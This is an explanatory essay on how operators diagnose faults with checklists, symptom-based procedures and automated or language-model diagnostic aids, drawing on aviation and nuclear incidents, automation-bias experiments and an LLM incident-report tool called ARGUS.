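Burian found that pilots often tried things before reaching for a checklist. Some of these actions helped them work out what had happened and choose the right checklist. In other cases, the crew was carrying out checklist steps from memory, including steps that were neither urgent nor meant to be memorised. On a Boeing 727 in 1996, an air-conditioning unit shut off and the flight engineer, without consulting the checklist, opened a valve that it said to close. The aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure. Three people in the cockpit, including the captain, briefly lost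 consciousness before the first officer, who had put on an oxygen mask, took the aircraft to a lower altitude.

Investigating further can also be dangerous. The crew of Alaska Airlines flight 261 completed every relevant checklist for a problem with the horizontal tail, then kept troubleshooting, partly to find out how well they could control the aircraft. The extra troubleshooting appears to have made the problem worse, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific. Advice to gather more evidence should therefore warn that moving a damaged control to see what happens may not be safe, though reading another gauge usually is.

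### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including a relief pilot and two captains taking part in a training check. A few minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in the No. 2 engine burst and fragments tore through the left wing. The crew heard two loud bangs and then saw a message that the turbine was overheating, according to ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the final report by Australia's transport accident investigators.

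The procedure for the overheat message was to reduce the engine to idle and monitor it for 30 seconds. During the wait, the first officer saw a fire warning that lasted one or two seconds. The display then returned to the overheat message and restarted the 30-second wait. The crew decided to shut the engine down, and during the shutdown another message indicated that the engine had failed.

The restarted wait did not suit what the crew now knew. They had heard the bangs and seen a fire warning, which gave them much more reason to suspect serious damage than an overheat message alone. Investigators later found that a fire had burned briefly under the engine's cover and gone out by itself, so the warning may well have been correct. But once the warning disappeared, the display showed the same procedure as before.

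Even so, the ATSB treats the shutdown as part of the overheat procedure and found that the crew followed standard procedures throughout. The pilots used discretion that the procedure allowed, rather than rejecting the checklist.

The crew did depart from the sequence when they dealt with the fuel. They had begun a fuel transfer as part of the engine failure procedure, but when several more fuel messages appeared, they decided not to transfer any more because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact. While the others worked through the messages, the second officer went into the cabin and saw fuel trailing from the left wing in a stream about half a metre wide. Moving fuel into a damaged part of the system could have increased the leak.

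The crew needed about 50 minutes to complete the initial procedures. Because there were five pilots, one could fly and another could read the messages while a third went to look at the wing. Two pilots would have found this much harder, so the flight is weak evidence of how a normal crew would cope. It does show that a crew can follow most of a long series of procedures and still refuse a step that no longer seems safe.

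After landing, the crew turned the engine switches off, and most of the cockpit displays went blank. The fire commander outside asked them to shut down the No. 1 engine, and the first officer replied that they already had. But damage to the aircraft had left the engine running, and firefighters stopped it with foam about three hours after landing. An electronic checklist that sensed only the position of the engine switch would have marked the shutdown as complete.

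### Three Mile Island and symptom-based procedures

Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania treated the wrong problem for more than two hours on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open and let water escape. The valve's light in the control room showed whether the valve had power to open, rather than whether it was actually open. When the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed.

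The operators also believed the cooling system contained too much water. Its pressure was falling, as it would with a leak, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. Their training had stressed the danger of letting the tank fill completely. They therefore cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water, and part of the reactor core later melted.

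A printed list of alarms might have helped the operators work out the order of events, but the printer fell more than two hours behind. They had to decide what to do with the pumps long before it printed the alarms for that period.

Many emergency procedures at the time were event-based. Operators first had to decide which fault had occurred, such as a leak or a broken steam pipe, and then follow the procedure for it. Even good instructions for a leak were of little use to operators who thought the system was too full. After the accident, the US nuclear industry moved towards symptom-based procedures, which start from the plant's condition. Operators check whether the core has enough cooling and whether pressure and water are within safe limits, then act on any problem they find.

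In the cooling plant, an event-based procedure would have one page for a failed motor and another for a dead power supply. A symptom-based one might read, "If flow is low, start the standby pump. If flow does not return within 30 seconds, open the reserve tank." The operator can protect the equipment without knowing why the first pump stopped.

A procedure based on symptoms still depends on accurate readings. If scale on two temperature sensors makes hot water appear cool, an operator following the symptoms has no reason to act. Restoring a safe condition also doesn't always remove the cause. For example, operators can replace water as quickly as it leaks out, but someone eventually has to find the leak.

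### Crews whose situation the procedures did not fit

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested the view that operators only have to read and follow emergency procedures. Their study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, used training simulators at two nuclear plants, with up to 11 crews from each. The crews faced variants of two emergencies, and the researchers analysed videos and partial transcripts of 38 cases. The procedures gave detailed instructions on which readings to check and how to respond, but the researchers chose emergencies that these instructions didn't fully cover.

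In the first emergency, water leaked from the reactor's cooling system into the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after a shutdown. Crews at one plant had to find and isolate the leak without explicit guidance. The other plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but earlier procedures didn't always lead crews to it, and it didn't cover a second leak, from the residual heat removal system into another cooling system.

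Most crews looked for the leaks themselves, using plant diagrams and printed alarms. They also had to keep working through the main procedures to reach the one for cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure. Some noticed that they were going through the procedures in a loop and found a different path.

In the second emergency, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, which normally carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the pressuriser was also leaking, as at Three Mile Island, and the procedures didn't help the crews identify the leak. They were already cooling the plant to restore the water supply, and this cooling produced some of the same signs as the leak. To diagnose the leak, they had to realise that their own actions couldn't explain everything they saw.

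Most crews managed it, but in one variant, two crews with a leaking valve at first attributed the signs to the cooling and decided not to start a safety system. Their explanation was partly correct, which probably made the mistake easier to make. In the cooling plant, an operator who has just turned down the flow might likewise dismiss a further drop caused by a failing pump.

That variant also tested whether crews would follow instructions that would make things worse. After restoring the water supply, crews had to return to the procedure they had been using before the supply was lost. Some of its steps would have cut off the water again. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. The procedure writers had anticipated the problem but left it to the operators' judgement.

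Crews did less well in the other variant, where the instruction was vaguer. A caution in the procedure let them start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most didn't realise the decision was theirs, and most let conditions worsen until a more explicit criterion was met.

In each scenario, at least one crew had difficulty identifying the source of the problem and responding to it. Roth and colleagues put the rate at about 10% of crews. This figure is very uncertain, because one crew out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. It also applies only to emergencies chosen for their difficulty. Since every crew used the same general type of procedure, the experiment can't show whether symptom-based procedures produce fewer misdiagnoses than event-based ones.

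The study is much stronger evidence that diagnosis remains necessary. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures had greatly reduced operators' need to invent a response during an emergency, but had not eliminated their need to understand what was happening. An earlier, smaller exercise with crews of training instructors suggests that following procedures can take attention away from diagnosis. Those crews worked on the diagnosis mainly when the procedures were less demanding.

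### Missing and unusable checklists

Pilots also run into gaps in their checklists. In March 2000, the crew of a Boeing 737-700 received alerts that the captain's airspeed and altitude disagreed with the first officer's. Other readings then went wrong, and the captain's airspeed and altitude indicators eventually disappeared from the display. The captain searched the checklists but found none for the situation. The weather was good and the crew returned safely to the airport, where mechanics found a badly damaged vane on the outside of the aircraft. Burian points out that designers can't foresee every fault, but they can do more to consider what happens when a computer receives wrong information. Even a checklist written for an alert may not cover the cause. The 737 MAX crew that landed safely used three checklists, none of them for a faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

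Crews may also face smoke or fire without an alert, which leaves them no message to match with a checklist title. Burian (2015) notes in *Un-alerted Smoke and Fire* that the early signs are often ambiguous. Pilots may smell something before they can tell whether it comes from the air conditioning or from burning wires. A checklist that begins by requiring them to name the source helps little at that stage.

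A crew that knows the fault may still not find the right checklist in time. In 1980, the crew of Saudi Arabian Airlines flight 163 spent several minutes looking for a cargo fire checklist in the "Abnormal" section of their handbook, but it was in the "Emergency" section. All 301 people on board died. In 1998, Swissair flight 111 crashed about 20 minutes after its crew first noticed an unusual smell. Canadian investigators estimated that the smoke and fire checklists could have taken 30 minutes or more to complete. If a checklist takes that long, a crew that starts with the wrong one may not have time to try another.

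Burian drew on interviews with more than 50 crew members who had been through emergencies, abnormal situations or accidents, observed about as many pilots in simulators, and analysed checklists from more than 30 manufacturers and airlines. This is good evidence that checklist designers often make unrealistic assumptions but, like accident investigations, it can't show how often pilots choose the wrong checklist.

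### What electronic checklists prevent

The case for electronic checklists is that pilots using paper ones skip steps, lose their place and sometimes forget a checklist altogether. In *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, Boorman (2001) estimated how many past accidents three electronic designs might have prevented. He worked for Boeing, whose 777 already used one of the designs. He and a colleague selected 81 accidents from several hundred, all involving large jets with two-pilot cockpits between late 1978 and 2001.

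For each accident, they estimated the probability that the crew had made a checklist error. They then estimated the probability that each design would have prevented the accident if the error had occurred, and multiplied the two. If an error seemed 60% likely and a design had a 50% chance of preventing the accident, the design would be credited with preventing 0.3 of an accident. They added up these fractions to get the following totals.

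| Design | What it does | Estimated accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the aircraft's systems | Tracks steps; pilots choose emergency checklists from a menu | 8.3 |
| Connected, as on the 777 | Also selects checklists to match alerts and senses many switch positions | 15.2 |
| Connected, with extra alerts | Also alerts pilots to unfinished checklists before take-off or landing | 19.5 |

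Boorman describes two accidents in which an electronic checklist would have shown the crew the item it missed. Near Houston in 1996, a captain skipped the item for setting the hydraulic pumps to high, the landing gear did not extend normally, and the aircraft landed with its wheels up. In Detroit in 1987, a crew skipped the checklist that included the flaps and took off without setting them. The crash killed 156 people. Neither crew needed help diagnosing a fault when it missed the step, so these accidents provide little evidence about whether the same technology would help a crew that had misread an alert.

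One of the errors on Boorman's list is choosing the wrong emergency checklist. The 777 automatically selects the checklist that matches the alert, which stops a crew from reading "low oil pressure" and opening the checklist for a different alert. But if an engine has stopped and the only alert is for oil pressure, the automatic selection takes the crew to the wrong checklist. The 777 can also combine the steps for related failures and hold back checklists for their consequences, but only if the designers knew how those failures were related.

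Boorman's method credited an electronic checklist for preventing accidents but could not subtract any it might cause, so a design that prevented 15 accidents and caused three would still score 15. Boeing tried to avoid introducing new kinds of error, but a study of accidents involving paper checklists can't show whether it succeeded.

He also acknowledged that the two analysts "were not unbiased", since one had trained 777 pilots to use the electronic checklist and the other was an expert in its design, and that nobody had tested their probability estimates experimentally. Even if the totals are far too high, the benefit could still be worth having, because even a single accident like the one in Detroit is a terrible loss.

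Both Boorman and Mosier's group could be right, because a crew may skip fewer steps and still look less carefully at the aircraft. By Boorman's estimate, more than half of the 777 design's benefit came from features that a checklist not connected to the aircraft could also provide. Such a checklist can keep a crew from losing its place while leaving the diagnosis to them. The rest of the estimated benefit, 6.9 accidents, depended on matching checklists to alerts, sensing the switches, or both, and Boorman's totals don't separate the two.

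## How often do operators accept a wrong automated diagnosis?

Unlike a checklist that opens when an alert comes on, a diagnostic aid names the fault or ranks several possible faults, and the operator decides whether to believe it.

Some aids apply rules that engineers wrote, such as stored alarm patterns. Others use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled past cases. In the cooling plant, a classifier might put the probability of a motor fault at 85% because most of the stopped pumps in its records had motor faults.

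An operator who accepts a wrong automated diagnosis might have made the same mistake without the aid. To find out how much the aid contributed, researchers need to know how often people misdiagnose the same fault without it. They also need to know how much the aid helps when it is right, because an aid that causes some errors may prevent more.

### Students in a simulated flight

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who had none. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, appears to describe the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges that sometimes entered a red zone for ten seconds.

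Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The other students faced the same events without prompts.

| Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
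|---|---|---|
| 88 where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 where the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 where the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6, by subtraction |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. They still made about five fewer errors overall than the unaided students, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong.

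The students more likely made these errors because they were busy than because they overrated the aid. On average they guessed that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Checking a gauge meant looking away from the target, and a wrong button press had no serious consequences for a student earning course credit. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but they answered that question after the session, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just behaved.

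In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. On average they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference. The researchers had also given the partner a stack of multiplication problems, so the partner was not a dedicated checker.

These experiments show that busy people will act on a wrong prompt even when a correct reading is on the same screen. But the task was to press a labelled button, which is very different from explaining a fault, so the results can't establish how often a trained person would accept a wrong diagnosis.

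### Pilots and a false engine fire

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. Each flew a simulator alone, and an engine fire message appeared during the flight although the other engine indications were normal. The pilots generally shut the engine down. When they later explained their decision, they were likely to remember signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

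The experiment did not need a control group without the message, because those pilots would have had no reason to shut down a healthy engine. It is less clear whether the pilots who complied were wrong, since ignoring a real fire may destroy the aircraft, and a pilot who shuts down a good engine can usually land using the other. It can therefore be reasonable to act on a message that is probably false. But a pilot who knowingly made that choice would be expected to remember that the message was the only sign of fire.

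The false memories suggest that many pilots did not see it that way. They may have expected the other signs so strongly that they believed they had seen them, in which case the message changed how they read the instruments. Or they may have filled in the signs afterwards to make sense of what they had done. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a pilot's sincere account of an incident may include signs that were never there, so accident investigators have to check it against the recorded data.

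### An aid that was wrong once

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system in a simplified laboratory simulation. Their main task was to diagnose faults. Nine faults could occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including leaking valves, blocked valves and defective sensors. When the alarm came on, the student had to identify the fault and order the matching repair, while also recording carbon dioxide readings every minute and answering a communications check.

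The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could log which readings each student opened. Two to four readings were enough to identify most faults. For the hardest ones, the student also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded.

Fourteen students worked without an aid. The other 42 each used one of three versions of the aid, all of which named the fault. One version did only that, another also listed what to do, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told these students to check every diagnosis because the aid was not perfect. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

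When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 students using it (43%) followed its diagnosis. With a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. Only one of the 14 students without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault. If the aid had made no difference, a gap this large in this direction would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. When the aid was right, students using it ordered the correct repair first time in about 100% of cases, compared with 91% for those without it.

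The acceptance rate also varies between experiments. Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in earlier studies with much the same task. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reported the 75% figure but tested only 24 people. In that study, participants who had seen the aid miss faults during training watched more carefully for missed alarms, but were no less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

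The students' error rate did not rise as the aid took over more of the task. Six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid only named the fault, seven of 14 when it also listed actions, and five of 14 when it carried them out. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that did find a difference, among pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. One aid showed whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots did worse with a wrong aid than with none, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice didn't fit. The aid that recommended a response did more harm when it was wrong.

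### Checking and still agreeing

Of the 18 students who ordered the wrong repair suggested by the aid, 11 had first opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. The other seven had not checked its advice.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 article on the ethics of such errors, describes a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the aid without consulting easily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person is aware of that evidence and follows the aid anyway. The seven students who checked too little fit the weak form. The 11 who opened every reading would fit the strong form only if they had understood what the readings showed.

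Manzey and colleagues doubted that students who followed the wrong diagnosis had taken in the readings they checked. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual, as if nothing had surprised them. The researchers call this "looking but not seeing", meaning that the student keeps checking as a routine but no longer pays attention to the result.

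The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. People who notice a contradiction need time to puzzle over it, so noticing may have caused the extra seconds rather than resulted from them. Some students may also have read the numbers correctly but misunderstood them, although the researchers thought this unlikely after so much training.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, and the 2012 paper both describe a further experiment that tested the idea more directly. The 88 students in it used the version of the aid that carried out repairs. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected it. They then asked the students which readings they had opened and how those readings compared.

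Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed to check it. The other five had, but four of those seemed to have gone through the checks without properly taking in the readings. So at most one student clearly saw that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

Eleven people are too few to show how common each kind of error is, and a student could have understood a reading and forgotten it moments later. But in both experiments, a large share of those who made errors had opened the right readings. Someone in the cooling plant could open the sensor alarm, glance at it and still send for a mechanic, so a control-room log showing that an operator opened the correct screens is poor evidence that the operator checked the diagnosis.

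### The attention-based account

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that complacency, their term for monitoring an automated system too little, overlaps with automation bias because in both a person shifts attention from the automated task to other work. This is one explanation for both kinds of failure, since someone who doesn't open a reading and someone who opens it without taking it in have both withdrawn attention, at different points.

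Experience then reinforces the habit, because an operator who accepts a correct diagnosis without checking it saves time, suffers no harm and so has less reason to check the next one. A failure gives the operator more reason to check. On this account, people should make more errors when they have other work to do, when checking takes more effort and when the aid has not failed them before. Experts should be vulnerable too, since their attention is also limited.

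Students in the 2012 experiment skipped more checks when verifying a diagnosis took more effort, which supports the account. They completed 98% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, 93% when the fault needed three or four readings, and 91% when it also required an adjustment to the system. Students with the most automated aid skipped more of the hardest checks than the others did, mostly the adjustments.

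Students who had seen the aid fail were also less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In the experiment with 88 students, half saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Among students in the longer session, those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, and the others opened 92%. The difference lasted the whole session, even though the aid had given 20 correct diagnoses by the end.

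Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. If carelessness built up with each success, the second figure should have been higher, although groups of 22 could miss a moderate increase.

The role of competing tasks is also uncertain. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research that found automation bias in people who had only one task, and note that the difficulty of checking the aid may be enough to cause it. This extends the attention-based account without refuting it, but weakens its prediction that fewer tasks would reduce the bias. Giving an operator fewer tasks might not help if checking each diagnosis is still slow.

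### Physicians and trained classifiers

Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, showed 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants AI predictions, some of which were deliberately biased. The clinicians read written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The biased predictions followed patterns such as favouring pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The others came from a standard model.

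Without AI, the clinicians' judgements were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model's prediction. A biased model could highlight areas unrelated to the disease, which gave attentive clinicians a chance to notice the problem. With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. The 2.3-point difference from the biased model without explanations could easily be due to chance.

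The study was large and randomised, so it is strong evidence that wrong advice can mislead professionals. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, because highlighting part of an image is a limited way to explain a diagnosis. An explanation based on the patient's symptoms might be easier to challenge. A language model can write one, but fluent writing may also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

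In a more recent experiment, Rosbach and colleagues gave 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, a familiar task: estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI image classifier. In each round, they did half of the images against a ten-second countdown. The classifier was accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

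The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because one common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 560 readings with AI, participants crossed that threshold in the direction of the AI's advice 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The harmful changes were about 7% of all readings with AI.

The 7% can't be compared directly with the 43% in the life-support experiment. The 43% is a share of the people who received wrong advice, while the 7% is a share of all readings, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist was wrong from the start. A fair comparison would divide the 38 reversals by the number of readings in which the pathologist began with the right answer and then received wrong advice. If there were 150 such readings among the 560, for example, the rate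 would be 25%.

Although harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because most improvements don't cross the 25% line. If the true figure is 60%, a pathologist who moves from 90% to 70% cuts the error from 30 points to 10, but this doesn't count as a helpful change. After harmful changes, the final estimates were wrong by an average of 24 points, so these weren't all near misses.

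Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 each. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it.

Every participant worked alone first and with AI second. An important weakness of the experiment is that no group repeated the task without AI, which would have shown how much answers change and improve without advice. Pathologists often disagree on these estimates, and the same person may give a different answer two weeks later, so some of the 38 changes could have happened without any advice. Practice could also explain part of the improvement.

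### Experts and familiar tasks

The pathologists' final estimates reflected both their own earlier judgement, which had a weight of 0.55 in a statistical model, and the AI's, which had a weight of 0.44. With the countdown, the weights were almost equal. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that the pathologists shifted their estimates towards the AI's.

A shift of this size may be reasonable. As the researchers acknowledge, if two estimates are independent and equally accurate, the best way to combine them is to average them, which gives each a weight of one half. The better evidence of bias is that poor advice still shifted the estimates, although less than good advice did. The pathologists apparently noticed that some of the AI's answers were weak but could not ignore them completely.

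More experienced participants relied less on the AI's advice. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a predicted difference of 0.18 between participants with less than five years in the field and those with more than 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the result is better evidence about differences among established specialists than about novices. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when software disagreed with them.

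Earlier medical studies also found fairly low rates. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which the pathology researchers used as their benchmark, found that clinicians abandoned a correct answer for a wrong automated one in 6% to 11% of cases. Students in simulations did so more often, but expertise may explain only part of the gap because the studies also differ in how often the advice was wrong and in what counts as a case.

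Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible. The pathology results are compatible with this, because people who rely less on an aid can still accept its errors. Expertise should help most when a specialist can quickly form a firm opinion before reading the advice. A refinery operator who has handled dozens of failed pumps may be able to do this for a motor fault, but not for a power failure that affects two apparently unrelated components. The aid is also more likely to be wrong about the power failure if its designers had few examples of such failures.

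People also sometimes reject correct advice. In two visual search experiments on time pressure, Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people using an automated aid mostly performed worse than the aid would have alone. A count of accepted wrong diagnoses leaves out the harm of rejecting correct ones. An operator who rejected every automated diagnosis would never follow a wrong one, but would gain nothing from the aid.

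### Ranked lists of possible faults

An aid can show several possible diagnoses in order of probability instead of just one. In the cooling plant, it might list a motor fault at 60%, a dead power supply at 25% and a jammed impeller at 15%. If those figures are accurate, an operator who always accepts the top candidate will be wrong 40% of the time. An operator who uses the list to decide what to check next could look for the sensor alarm to distinguish the dead power supply from the other two faults.

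An operator given a ranked list of diagnoses may stop at the first plausible one, as with a list of alarms. The lower entries may even do harm if the operator takes a low rank as proof that the aid has checked for a fault and ruled it out. If the correct fault isn't on the list, three plausible alternatives may make the search seem more thorough than it was.

The effect of a candidate's position in the list is hard to measure in everyday use, because the top candidate is usually the most likely fault. If operators choose it 80% of the time, they may be favouring its position or responding to its higher probability. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to show the same candidates in different orders. Even then, a participant who believes that the software sorted the list by probability would be right to treat the order as information. To isolate the effect of position, researchers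 could tell one group that the order is random and another that it reflects probability, then compare how often each group chooses the same fault when it is at the top and when it is at the bottom.

The aids in the flight and life-support experiments each gave only one answer, so the error rates don't establish how people would use a list of possible diagnoses. The experiments suggest that a study of lists should record whether participants understood the evidence for the lower diagnoses, because people can open a reading without taking it in.

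### When an imperfect aid still reduces errors

Suppose 100 faults occur, and operators behave like the students in the 2012 life-support experiment. Without an automated aid, they misdiagnose nine. With the aid, they make no mistakes when its diagnosis is right, and they accept its diagnosis 43% of the time when it is wrong. Suppose also that everyone who rejects a wrong diagnosis then finds the correct fault.

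| Aid's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses from the aid | Wrong diagnoses that operators accept | Errors without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | About 2 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | About 4 | 9 |
| 79% | 21 | About 9 | 9 |
| 70% | 30 | About 13 | 9 |

An aid that is right 95% of the time reduces the errors from nine to about two, even though operators accept almost half of its mistakes. If they accepted all five mistakes, they would still make fewer errors than without the aid. The aid stops helping only when its accuracy drops to about 79%. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports the same opposing effects in an air traffic experiment. Compared with working unaided, participants judged possible aircraft conflicts more accurately when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

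In practice, the acceptance rate would vary with how often the aid fails. Operators who saw an aid fail on one fault in five would probably check it more carefully and might accept fewer than 43% of its mistakes. They might also reject some correct diagnoses, which would reduce the aid's benefit. The table is most realistic for an aid that rarely fails, because its users have little experience of being misled.

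It also treats every error as equally serious. Suppose that operators working alone make nine errors, mostly by confusing two kinds of valve, and each error wastes a few minutes. The aid prevents these errors but misdiagnoses rare faults where the wrong repair could damage the plant. At 95% accuracy, it would do more harm than good if each of the two remaining errors were more than about four times as harmful as an ordinary one. A designer therefore needs to know how many faults the aid gets wrong, which ones they are, and whether an operator working alone would have recognised them.

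## What do summaries written by language models do to human diagnosis?

A language model, an AI system that generates text, can write a short account of what went wrong, what caused it and what to do next, whereas older diagnostic aids name a fault or rank several. Much of the research on these accounts comes from cloud software and computer security rather than control rooms.

Researchers have to measure errors in summaries separately from errors in operators' diagnoses, because an operator can notice a mistake in a summary and not be misled, or be led to the wrong fault by an accurate summary. Errors in the summaries are easier to measure because researchers don't have to recruit operators.

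### From an alarm list to a story

In the invented cooling plant, a dead power supply caused four alarms: sensor B faulty, pump stopped, low flow and high temperature. Both of these summaries are accurate:

- "The cooling pump stopped, causing low flow and high temperature. Sensor B also has a fault."
- "Sensor B and the cooling pump failed within a second of each other. The flow then dropped and the water overheated."

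Both summaries mention all four alarms. But the first suggests a broken pump, and the word "also" makes the sensor alarm sound like a separate, minor problem. The second suggests that something disabled both components. An alarm list contains no "also" or "causing", so operators must infer any connection themselves and know that they might be wrong. In a summary, the model's guesses about causes look like the facts it took from the alarms.

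Most summaries also leave out some alarms by design. In an alarm flood like the one at Milford Haven, operators might only have time to read the summary, so they would never see an alarm that the model had dropped because it didn't fit.

A summary can also leave out a disagreement between sensors. On the A321 with two frozen sensors, the summary "Angle-of-attack sensor 3 has failed" would have been easier to read than the three sensors' readings, but it would have omitted the readings that could prove it wrong.

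Unlike jurors, who have to build a story from the evidence, an operator who reads a summary starts with one. Judging whether that story sounds plausible is quicker than working out an explanation from the alarms, but the operator may be less likely to think of a different explanation.

### A report that gives the cause first

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a tool that writes reports on failures in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. The tool began as a master's thesis project with an unnamed company. Such tools are already in practical use. OpenDerisk, a broader system that *ARGUS* cites, carries out more than 60,000 diagnostic runs a day.

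When an alert reaches the engineers' chat channel, ARGUS looks up troubleshooting steps for that type of alert, similar past incidents and background notes. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then requests live data, such as error logs and memory use, and after each result either requests more or writes its report. It has read-only access. Its instructions require it to cite evidence for every claim and to write "Unknown" where it has none. A separate check rejects the report if the model hasn't gathered a minimum set of evidence for that type of alert.

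The report begins with a title and an explanation of the alert, followed by the root cause, how it led to the failure, and the detailed evidence. The reader has to click to open the last section, which lists the sources the model consulted and the data requests that failed.

Senja and colleagues chose this order so that an engineer in a hurry would see the most useful information first. But the engineer then reads the evidence already knowing the conclusion, and may never open the section that shows what the model couldn't check. We can't tell from the earlier experiments on order how much this matters, because they rearranged pieces of evidence rather than putting a conclusion before the evidence.

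The researchers tested ARGUS once on each of ten faults that they had caused deliberately. By their count, it identified the correct root cause every time, although the final scores rated two of the ten diagnoses only partly correct. Three of the faults triggered the same alert for different reasons, and ARGUS told them apart, so it was using more than the alert's name. The result is promising, but ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

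Two people scored the reports, and a working on-call engineer then reviewed their scores and lowered several that both had marked as perfect. One report recommended checking the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although nothing in its evidence concerned Vault. Another suggested looking for a missing program file in a registry that had never held it. Both scorers missed these problems, even though they had a scoring guide and were not handling a live incident. The sample is tiny, but it shows that careful readers can miss errors in a well-organised report.

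ARGUS also gives each report a confidence rating. In an earlier version, the model set this rating, but the ratings varied between runs of the same test. The rating now follows a fixed rule based on the share of data requests that succeeded and the number of types of background material that ARGUS found, so it measures how well the search went rather than whether the diagnosis is right. Under the published rule, seven of the ten reports qualify for "Very High", including the two whose diagnoses were only partly correct. The other three, all with fully correct diagnoses, qualify for "High".

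A report can also give an intermediate cause and leave out the underlying one. In a real incident at the company, ARGUS correctly reported that a job had failed because the system couldn't fetch a program file. An automatic clean-up policy had deleted the file from Amazon's storage, which ARGUS couldn't access, and nothing in the report suggested that there was more to find. In the cooling plant, a report that the pump had stopped would be correct but incomplete in the same way, because the power supply has no alarm.

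### Causes that models invent

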